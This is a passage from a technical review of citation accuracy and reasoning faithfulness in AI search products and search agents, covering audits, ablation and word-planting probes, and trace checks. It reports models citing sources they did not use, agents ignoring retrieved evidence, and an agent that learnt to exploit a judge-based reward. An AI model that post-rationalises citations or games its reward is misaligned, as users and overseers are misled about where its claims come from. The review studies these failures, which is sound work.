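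Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the comparison differently. Oumi assessed support only where it could find the exact passages that Google's links pointed to, and it could compare the two rounds on only 158 questions. The 37% and 56% are shares of all overviews for those questions, including incorrect ones. As shares of the correct overviews, they are about 42% and 60%.

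The rise is thus about as large as the Times reported, and probably too large to be due to chance. But it may not hold for the thousands of questions that Oumi left out. It could also come from a change in which passages Google links to, even if the pages as a whole supported the answers as well as before.

Google objected that SimpleQA, the question set Oumi used, contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong reference answers affect the accuracy figures but hardly affect the support figures, which come from comparing an overview with its own links. The choice of questions affects both sets of figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, and designed it for models without internet access. Google prefers a smaller set that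 it fact-checked itself. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%.

The Times article acknowledges that a checking model can make mistakes too. Oumi's checker was HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Webb reports almost no errors in a hand check of 25 overviews, but the sample is small and the result comes from the company that sells the technology.

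A checker that is too strict would overstate how many claims are unsupported in both rounds. If its error rates were the same in both, it would not create the rise by itself, and would make a real difference look smaller. But the error rates may differ. If Gemini 3 paraphrases its sources more freely than Gemini 2 did, a strict checker would reject more claims that its sources do support.

In one of the Times's examples, an overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction. His name is on the site's list, so a reader who opened the link could find the error. In another example, the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would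 know that the claim was doubtful but not which year was right.

Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University report the lowest citation support of the three audits. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for testing AI models. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction.

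The researchers could score only about half of the 24,060 statements in the overviews. Another 20.8% of the statements were factual claims with no citation. The corrected rate of 56.7% excludes these uncited claims, so it is not citation recall. Counting them as failures lowers the supported share to about 40%.

### One product, three support rates

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Gemini 3 round) | Agnoli and colleagues |
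|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions | Health conversations |
| Unit | Claim with one fact | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text compared | All collected pages cited in the overview | Linked passages only | Pages cited for that statement |
| Unavailable sources | Social media left out, so a claim may count as unsupported | Question left out | Statement left out, unless a readable page supports it |
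| Support | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The question set doesn't explain the whole difference. Xu and colleagues also covered health, and the cited pages supported 94.8% of those claims, about twice the uncorrected Northwestern rate. But their health results come from only 74 overviews. Trending searches are also usually a few words long, while half of the HealthBench questions have 31 words or more. The judge at Washington University could also combine several pages and find support on any of them, while at Northwestern the support had to come from a page attached to the same paragraph.

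How closely two audits agree can depend on whether support is measured by claim or by overview. In the Washington University audit, 89% of claims were supported, compared with 67% in Oumi's. The results by overview are closer. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the Washington University overviews. In Oumi's audit, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and even if every incorrect overview were also fully supported, the total would be only 48%. The Washington University overviews contained about 13 claims on average, compared with three in Oumi's, so each had more chances to include an unsupported one.

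A headline rate therefore can't show whether Google's citations got worse between April and September 2026. Measuring that change would require asking the same questions and using the same checker both times. It would also require saving the overviews, since Google can return different answers to identical searches made seconds apart.

### Dead and invented addresses

A cited web address may not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten products cited when answering 100 research questions. They requested each address and, if it failed, searched for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the address as stale, meaning that the page had existed and gone offline. Otherwise, they classed it as hallucinated,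 or invented.

Depending on the product, between 5% and 18% of the cited addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as failures. But a real page that went offline before anyone archived it also counts as invented, which inflates that rate. The researchers used answers others had collected earlier, so some pages may have disappeared after the product cited them.

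The study gives little reason to think that deep research agents, search agents that write long reports with many citations, in general invent addresses more often than simpler search products. Of the addresses given by the two agents tested, 10.7% counted as invented, against 4.8% for the eight simpler products. But most of the agents' addresses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler products.

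Checking automatically whether a cited web address exists is much easier than checking whether the source supports the claim. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses confirmed as dead or invented fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 (on the narrower count that the tool uses), from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, although most of those sampled were live or merely blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

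A working link may still lead to an irrelevant page. If a model replaced an invented address with the first live page it found on the same subject, it would do well on this test, but its claim would be no easier to verify.

### Citation scores for deep research

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news. In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to generative search engines and deep research products. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in various fields. The table gives some of the results, with GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison.

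| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

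The results differ so much between products that an average would mean little. GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary search, so accuracy doesn't depend on the model alone.

However, the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's figures also seem inconsistent. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four should be accurate. The judge considered about seven statements per report relevant to the question, but almost none of these had support in any listed source. Both figures could be right if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. An auditor would need the individual verdicts to check this.

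Other benchmarks give quite different scores. Rao and colleagues cite a range of 78% to 94% for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. They report that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark that also covers completeness and objectivity. The tasks, systems and scoring rules all differ between the two benchmarks, so the lower score on DRACO does not mean that citations got worse.

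How an evaluation treats unreachable pages can change its score considerably. Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the addresses and left them out of the calculations that need a page's text. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench assumes that cited pages are retrievable. If 18.5% of a product's citations were dead, the rate that Rao and colleagues measured for Gemini's agent, and 90% of the rest were accurate, only about 73% of all its citations would lead to a page that supports the claim. Leaving out dead links makes sense for measuring how well a product represents the pages it cites, but not for measuring how many of its claims a reader can verify.

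### Unused sources and changed pages

Even perfect recall and precision would not show that a system used its sources. Agnoli and colleagues scored overviews for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians, and found almost no relationship between those scores and how well an overview's citations supported it. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points, compared with 40.4% for those without.

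Gemini may have answered largely from its training and found matching pages afterwards, which would be post-rationalisation. But the sources may also have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Outsiders don't know what text Google gives Gemini for an overview, as Webb acknowledges, so they can't settle the question by reading the links.

The cited page may also have changed since the system answered. In the Washington University audit, only 48.2% of claims about climate had support, by far the lowest rate of any category. Xu and colleagues attribute this mostly to weather forecasts. An overview might give the correct temperature from Google's own weather data and link to a forecast page. The researchers often captured that page hours or days later, when it showed new figures.

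Changes to a page can also make a bad citation look good. If page D didn't give Sam Mendes's nationality when the system cited it, and an editor later added the word "American" by mistake, an auditor would find support that wasn't there at the time. To rule out either kind of error, the auditor needs a copy of the page from when the system answered. An archived copy from around that date may be enough for a film biography, but a weather page can change within the hour.

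## Whether the cited source was used

An archived copy of page D would show whether the page gave Sam Mendes's nationality when the system cited it, but not whether the system got the nationality from that page. The model may have written the sentence from memory and added the citation afterwards.

Some systems post-rationalise in this way by design. Wallat and colleagues describe systems in which the model writes an answer without citations and a separate search then looks for pages that support it. If the log records that search, an auditor knows that the citations don't show where the answer came from.

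Other systems have the model write the answer and its citations together, from passages already in the prompt. An auditor can't detect post-rationalisation from these systems' logs alone. Detecting it requires running the model again with a changed prompt, either adding text to a passage that the model did not cite or removing passages.

### Planting words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this condition into a probe:

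1. The model answers a question from five passages and attaches citations.
2. The software copies the cited words from the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for those words.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same paper, describes a model that was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of the unfinished last sentence of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

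The model was Command-R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved texts. When the researchers planted the words in a randomly chosen passage, like the one about Nixon, the model repeated the original words in 936 of 1,344 reruns and cited the doctored passage in 116 of those 936 (12%). The rate rose to 57% (273 of 476) when they used a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% (290 of 525) when they used one it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude reruns in which the model changed its wording. With all reruns included, the rates are about 9%, 39% and 35%.

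### A control without planting

A raw count of this kind doesn't show how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the probe with a control and subtracted the result:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of claims for which the model cites the doctored passage. The second is the same share when the prompt lacks the planted words but is otherwise identical. The difference is how much the planted words raised that share.

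Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave it five passages found with BM25. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could change which passage it cited but could not add a second citation. The software took the four consecutive words with the most characters in each claim and added them to the end of another passage.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

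The passage in this episode was retrieved but not cited in the original answer, which is the case Khan and Bhuyan treat as their main measure. The control rate here is zero, so the raw rate needs no correction. No further runs are needed to establish this, because deleting the four words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always picks the most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for the claim.

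| Dataset | Claims whose citation moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan give the rate for the first three datasets, which draw on Wikipedia, as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined count is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study can't show which of these differences explains its low rate. Either way, a model's rate can change from one dataset to another.

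When the researchers swapped in a passage from a different question, they needed a control without planted words, because the new passage might attract citations by itself. In that control, the models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites page A for the sentence about Demme and page C for a sentence about Robert Zemeckis. A researcher plants words from the Demme sentence in page C, reruns the model and counts a success if the new answer cites page C anywhere. The control rate was 100%, because the original answer already cited page C. With the words planted, the rate was between 79% and 90% on the four datasets. Planting the words therefore made the model 10 to 21 percentage points less likely to cite the passage, presumably because any change to a prompt can disturb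 an answer. Without the control, the same rates would have looked like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

Counting only the sentence about Demme removes the artefact. The rate caused by planting is then between 10.6% and 19.7%, although three of the four figures are each based on fewer than 50 questions. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations attached to the copied words, so their 55% may not have the same fault.

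### Agents trained to give correct answers

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train search agents, rewarding final answers that match a reference. This training might also teach an agent to rely on what it finds, and so to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. Each agent got the same five passages as the original model and could not search for more.

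The agents showed no detectable improvement over the original model. On Natural Questions, citations moved in 14.0% of cases for the original model and in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% for the agents. Over all four datasets, the differences from the original model ranged from 1.6 points better to 4.3 points worse. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically clear, and there the agent did worse: R-Search had a rate of 5.9% on RAGTruth, against 2.9% for the original model. This is less surprising given that the reward doesn't depend on the citations, so an agent that answers correctly isn't penalized for citing the wrong passage.

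The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, which is large relative to rates this low. No agent could have improved by seven points on RAGTruth, where the original rate was 2.9%. On Natural Questions, the confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so its training might have halved the rate. The results do rule out the possibility that training on correct answers nearly eliminates the problem on Natural Questions or HAGRID.

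The fixed passages may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. Search-R1 would normally have been able to search again, which may be why it declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The two rates therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe in training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows planted words. This would take little compute, since it needs no second model as a judge. But an agent could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite passages it had not used.

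### What a moved citation proves

The experiment doesn't show that the citation to the Ledger article was unfaithful from the start. In the first run, the article stated the fact and nobody had planted anything, so the model may well have read the answer there. It may even have done so in the second run and then attached the wrong citation number. Testing this would require removing the article and checking whether the answer changed, which the probe doesn't do.

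It is also debatable whether the second citation is wrong. The model had instructions to answer only from the numbered passages, and the doctored summary contained "Heath Ledger plays the" shortly after a mention of the Joker, so a model that cites the summary could be following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but have not checked by hand how often it applies. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so any citation that moved only moved to another part of that document.

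Wallat and colleagues tested a related worry, that the doctored passages might be enough to produce the claim. When the model had cited a doctored passage, they gave it that passage alone. It reproduced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on where the words had been planted. With only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 41%, going by the paper's counts. They conclude that most doctored passages don't contain the claim, which seems right. But the second result is oddly low for passages the model had itself cited, so either many of the original citations were unfaithful or its wording is too unstable for this test.

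A citation that doesn't change under the probe is also weak evidence that the model used the source. A model could answer from memory, look for a passage that states the fact, and cite the Ledger article both times. The probe would miss this more careful kind of post-rationalisation, so its rate is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations. The rate measures how easily matching words attract a citation, and anyone who writes a web page can add such words to it.

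### Removing one passage at a time

Ablation tests use more directly. The simplest version removes one passage at a time. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that does this for documents and combines the result with the citations. When document *i* is missing, its influence score is

φ(*i*) = 0.8 × Δ*a* + 0.2 × Δ*c*

Here Δ*a* is one minus the overlap between the words of the old and new answers (the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in either), and Δ*c* is the same calculation for the two sets of citations. Each document then gets one of four labels:

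| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi give the example question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model had ten documents, answered correctly that both were American, and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so its answer would pass the usual checks. The ablation labelled one of the cited documents as used, the other as a hallucinated citation, and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more likely to answer "American".

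Much of this has a simpler explanation. The mean influence score in the example was 0.97, and no score can exceed 1. If that is the mean over the ten documents, even the lowest score must have been at least 0.65, allowing for rounding. Removing the "hallucinated" document therefore changed the output a great deal, only slightly less than removing the others did. It got its label because the threshold is normally the median score for that question, so about half the documents or more will count as influential however large or small the scores are.

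Scores this high for nearly every document suggest that the measure is picking up changes of wording. "Yes" and "Both were American" have no words in common, so switching between them gives Δ*a* its maximum value of 1 although the answer is the same. The citation part is also biased. If the model cites two documents and one is removed, the new set of citations can't match the old one, so the removed document gets a nonzero influence score even if the model never relied on it. This resembles the artefact in the planting probe, where the result came from how passages were chosen.

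The score can also be low when a document did influence the model. In an example from Faizan and Alharthi, removing a document lowers the probability of the model's chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6. The word is still the most probable, so the printed answer doesn't change and the score is low.

A single question is also weak evidence. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but turned the ablation off, because with ten documents it takes about 11 runs per question instead of one. Their results show an aggregate influence of zero only because they didn't measure it.

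### Two passages with the same fact

Even a perfect measure of change would give misleading results when sources repeat each other. Suppose a prompt contains three passages. A and B both state that Jonathan Demme directed *Philadelphia*, and C is about the film's music. With invented numbers, the model's probability of answering "Jonathan Demme" is:

- 0.9 with all three passages
- 0.9 without A, because B still states the fact
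- 0.9 without B, because A still states it
- 0.9 without C
- 0.3 without A and B, when the model has only its training to go on.

Together, the passages tripled the probability of the answer, but removing one at a time gives A, B and C each a score of zero. An auditor would conclude from these scores that the model used none of the passages and that its citation to A was post-rationalised. The test fails because it measures only whether the model needed A in addition to everything else.

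Search results are full of such repetition, since pages about the same film tend to state the same facts. Removing a source raises another problem with search agents, because they can look for a replacement. The agents of Terrenzi and colleagues may have done this when entities disappeared from their graph.

### Random subsets and Shapley values

The solution is to remove passages in combination. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with random subsets. It treats the parts of a prompt, usually sentences, as separate sources and proceeds as follows.

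1. The software draws random subsets of the sources, with every subset equally likely.
2. For each subset, it computes the probability that the model would write the original answer, word for word. The model doesn't generate a new answer.
3. It converts each probability *p* to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a number between 0 and 1.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources are present. The weight of each source is its score.

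The method keeps the original words fixed, so it avoids ProvenAI's trouble with rewording. It also detects a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6. However, the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which the printed answer doesn't include.

In the Demme example, C makes no difference, so the four combinations of A and B are enough. An ordinary least-squares fit to them gives A and B a weight of 1.52 each.

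| Passages kept | Actual probability | Actual logit | Fitted logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.96 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| B only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.09 | 0.48 |

The method shows that both passages matter, which removing them one at a time did not. But it fits poorly because a linear model treats each passage as adding the same amount whether or not the other is present. It underestimates the effect of losing both passages, and the auditor can't tell from its two weights that either passage would have been enough. Comparing the fitted values with the actual ones would at least show that something is wrong. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of removing one source at a time, but the two methods give different results when passages are duplicated.

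A statement usually depends on only a few sources, and the fitting procedure, Lasso, favours solutions in which most weights are zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the method can therefore work with fewer ablations than there are sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 ablations for 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would take 98.

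ContextCite can also score a single statement within a longer answer, but it then holds the earlier part of the answer fixed, which can hide the statement's dependence on a source. If the model's first sentence names Demme as the director and its third repeats the name, the third may be just as probable without passages A and B, because the model can copy the name from the first.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether the sources found this way support the statement. If an agent lists Sam Mendes as an American director because it misread a review, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the review. A source that was used but doesn't support the statement is a sign that the statement may be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that giving a model these sources greatly improved its ability to check its own statements.

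Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit differently. To calculate them, one adds the passages to an empty prompt in every possible order and averages how much each passage raises the probability when it is added. Whichever of A and B comes first raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets 0.3 on average. C gets zero.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Documents that contribute equally get equal values, a document that never contributes gets nothing, and the values add up to the total. Here that total is 0.6, the difference between having all the passages and having none. The starting value of 0.3 also helps an auditor, because it shows how well the model would have done from memory.

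However, if a third page copies the same sentence, equal shares give each of the three 0.2, and with 60 copies each gets 0.01. A fact that the answer depends on heavily could then seem to have no important source. An auditor can avoid this by grouping the copies first and removing them together.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the passages, and each extra passage doubles the number of subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses the smaller of 2ⁿ and 10*n* model calls for *n* documents as a rule of thumb. According to the paper, its approximation assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic for documents retrieved for the same question.

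| Method | Ablations for 10 passages | Ablations for 98 sentences | Scores of A and B in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 10 | 98 | 0 and 0 |
| ContextCite | Chosen by the user | 32 in the published example | 1.52 and 1.52 (logits) |
| Shapley values, rule of thumb | 100 | 980 | About 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Shapley values, exact | 1,024 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.3 and 0.3 |

Even the exact calculation is feasible for one disputed answer with ten passages, but it takes too much computation to check every answer from a busy service. *AttriBoT* reduces the computation needed for single removals with shortcuts such as testing a smaller model in place of the one that gave the answer. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores match those of the original model.

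### How one model decides to cite

Ablation can show that an answer depended on a passage, but not why the model cited that passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the reason in the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model short factual questions with one document each and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They paired each question once with a document that stated the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence that had the same structure.

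They then used activation patching. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers copied some of these from one version of the run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between an opening bracket, which would start a citation, and a full stop, which would end the sentence without one. If copying an activation from the run with the relevant document makes the model start a citation in the other run, the decision to cite depends on information in that activation.

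Whether the model cited the relevant document depended largely on a match between names in the document and the question. When the document mentioned Uganda, the first layer's processing of that name affected how the model represented "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activation at that one word between the two versions was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both. Later layers appeared to combine this signal with others. Corrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore much of it, which suggests that several conditions may have had to hold at once.

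van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", at the moment of writing it. This was not among the most decisive points. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by a shallow rule that runs alongside the production of the answer. That would fit the planting probe, in which a few matching words were enough to move a citation, although the probe concerned different models and the choice between several passages.

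They could also make the model cite more or less often. Strengthening the components they had identified by 20% recovered more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still very low. None of this makes the citations more faithful, because strengthening the components would add citations whether or not the model had relied on the documents.

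The separation between answering and citing is less certain than the name matching. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Strengthening the citing components on HotpotQA also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests that those components play some part in answering.

The choice of documents may also have made shallow matching look more important than it is. The relevant document named Uganda and answered the question, while the unrelated one presumably did neither, so the model could tell them apart by the name alone. A document that says "Uganda borders Kenya" would separate the two cues, because it names Uganda without giving the capital.

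## The written reasoning of search agents

A citation shows at most where a claim came from. The trace of a search agent seems to explain more, because the agent writes between searches what it has learnt and what it wants to look up next. Part of a run on the Oscar question might look like this:

| Part of the run | Content | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Hanks won for *Philadelphia*, so I need its director. | The model wrote these words. |
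| Search | *Philadelphia* 1993 film director | The software sent this query. |
| Result | A passage that names Jonathan Demme | The search tool returned this text. |
| Thought | Demme directed it. I still need his nationality. | The model wrote these words. |
| Answer, after more searches | Jonathan Demme | The model gave this answer. |

The software logs the queries and results, but the reasons for a search appear only in the text the model writes. An auditor can be confident that the agent searched for a film's director, but the only evidence of why it did so is the model's explanation.

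People nevertheless read such text as an explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives the example of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR analysed the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents and reported that one agent had considered sacrificing its own success for the group. The paper points out that such an analysis assumes the reasoning is faithful, or at least reliably correlated with how the model reached its answer.

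### Three checks on a run

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, test whether the parts of a run fit together. Their framework, VERITAS, has three checks:

- **Think-Search** asks whether a search follows from the thought just before it. An entailment model and a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each give a verdict.
- **Information-Think** asks whether the thought after a search result makes use of that result. The judge decides.
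- **Think-Answer** asks whether the last thought supports the final answer. The simpler version looks for the words of the answer in the last thought, and another version uses the entailment model.

In one run that fails the Information-Think check, the question was what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs that lists his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. In its next thought, the agent wrote that there was no information about her husband. An auditor who compares the search result with that thought can see that the agent overlooked Samuel Sachs's name.

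The table gives four agents' scores on HotpotQA, based on the judge's verdicts for Think-Search and the word match for Think-Answer. Search-R1 and ReSearch are two of the agents whose citations moved when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in another passage.

| Agent | Exactly correct answers | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
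| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Search-R1 used the search result in its next thought only 56.4% of the time. The version trained with an extra reward for correct formatting used it much less often but answered slightly more questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues read some of this version's traces and found that it often went straight to the next query without discussing the documents, and tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. The documents were still in its prompt, so they may have shaped the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. It may also have answered from memory, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

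The Information-Think score may also be too high. By definition, the thought should be a valid summary of the result or a valid deduction from it, but the judge is told only to check whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". A thought such as "This page praises *American Beauty* as a great American film, so Sam Mendes is American" would probably pass because it considers the page, even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

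### How far the judges agree

For Information-Think, Zhou and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with those of a smaller model that they had trained to imitate an earlier version of Claude. On Search-R1's HotpotQA runs, the two agreed in 84.7% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the researchers also labelled 100 examples by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 87 of these labels and the smaller model matched 91. These results are encouraging, but labels from a single annotator on the team that built the method are weak evidence that either judge is reliable.

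The two versions of the Think-Answer check, a word match and an entailment model, agreed in only 68.0% of cases. The last thought supported 77.4% of Search-R1's answers according to the word match and 46.1% according to the entailment model. Zhou and colleagues prefer the word match because the entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the thought. However, the word match would count the last thought "It can't have been Jonathan Demme" as support for the answer "Jonathan Demme".

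For Think-Search, the judge and the entailment model agreed in 83.1% of cases, yet the reported kappa is only 0.13. Zhou and colleagues attribute such low values to nearly all searches passing, which makes agreement by chance likely. But at the reported pass rates of 81.7% and 76.7%, chance would produce about 66.9% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.49. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them on different sets of cases.

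### Rewarding the links between steps

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 to pass the checks. The new reward adds two small terms to the usual one for a correct answer:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × Information-Think + 0.02 × Think-Answer

They left out Think-Search because the agent already did well on it.

The version with only the Information-Think term gave the highest accuracy. Averaged over seven datasets, its Information-Think score rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 0.614 to 0.718. (The 0.564 given above for the untrained agent came from a different judge and a separate measurement.) On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the score rose only from 0.349 to 0.354. Also adding the Think-Answer term raised the average Think-Answer score from 0.808 to 0.870.

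The improvement in the reasoning is harder to interpret than the improvement in accuracy, because the smaller model both supplied the Information-Think reward and scored the finished agent. Some of the rise could come from the agent learning to write thoughts that this model approves of. When Zhou and colleagues used the extra reward from the start of training instead of introducing it later, the Information-Think score went up to 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They conclude that the agent had learnt to exploit the reward.

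*Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that trains a model to select useful references by number, then write its analysis, and only then answer. The model is rewarded for its format, choice of references and answer, with a bonus when all three are perfect. Because the references come first, the model can't choose them to match an answer it has already written, and Ren and colleagues argue that this reduces post-rationalisation. The model could still choose them to match an answer it has memorised but not yet written.

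The VERITAS checks have the same limit because they test whether each step fits the one before it. The steps about *Philadelphia* in the first table would pass that test even if the model could have named the director without searching. A run can also fail the checks even though its searches affected the answer, as may have happened with the agent that never discussed its documents. Finding out what the answer depended on requires changing part of the run.

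### Contradicting a thought

If a model depends on a step in its reasoning, then changing that step should change the output in a predictable way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes this as a basic test of whether written reasoning is faithful, and Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applies it as follows:

1. The agent answers a question, and the software keeps its reasoning steps and its answer *a*.
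2. Another model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, for example by reversing a fact or the direction of cause and effect.
3. The agent continues from the altered step, writes the remaining steps afresh and gives a new answer *a*\*.
4. A judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores how similar the two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. This score is *S*.

The faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

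A score near 0 means the answer stayed the same despite the contradiction. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the similarity exceeds one threshold and the strength of the alteration exceeds another, but gives no value for either threshold.

The experiment used an agent running on GPT-4o and always reversed the logic of the agent's first step. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change. The agent's answer was still almost the same as the original, with a similarity of 0.97 and so a φ of 0.03.

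| Type of question | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

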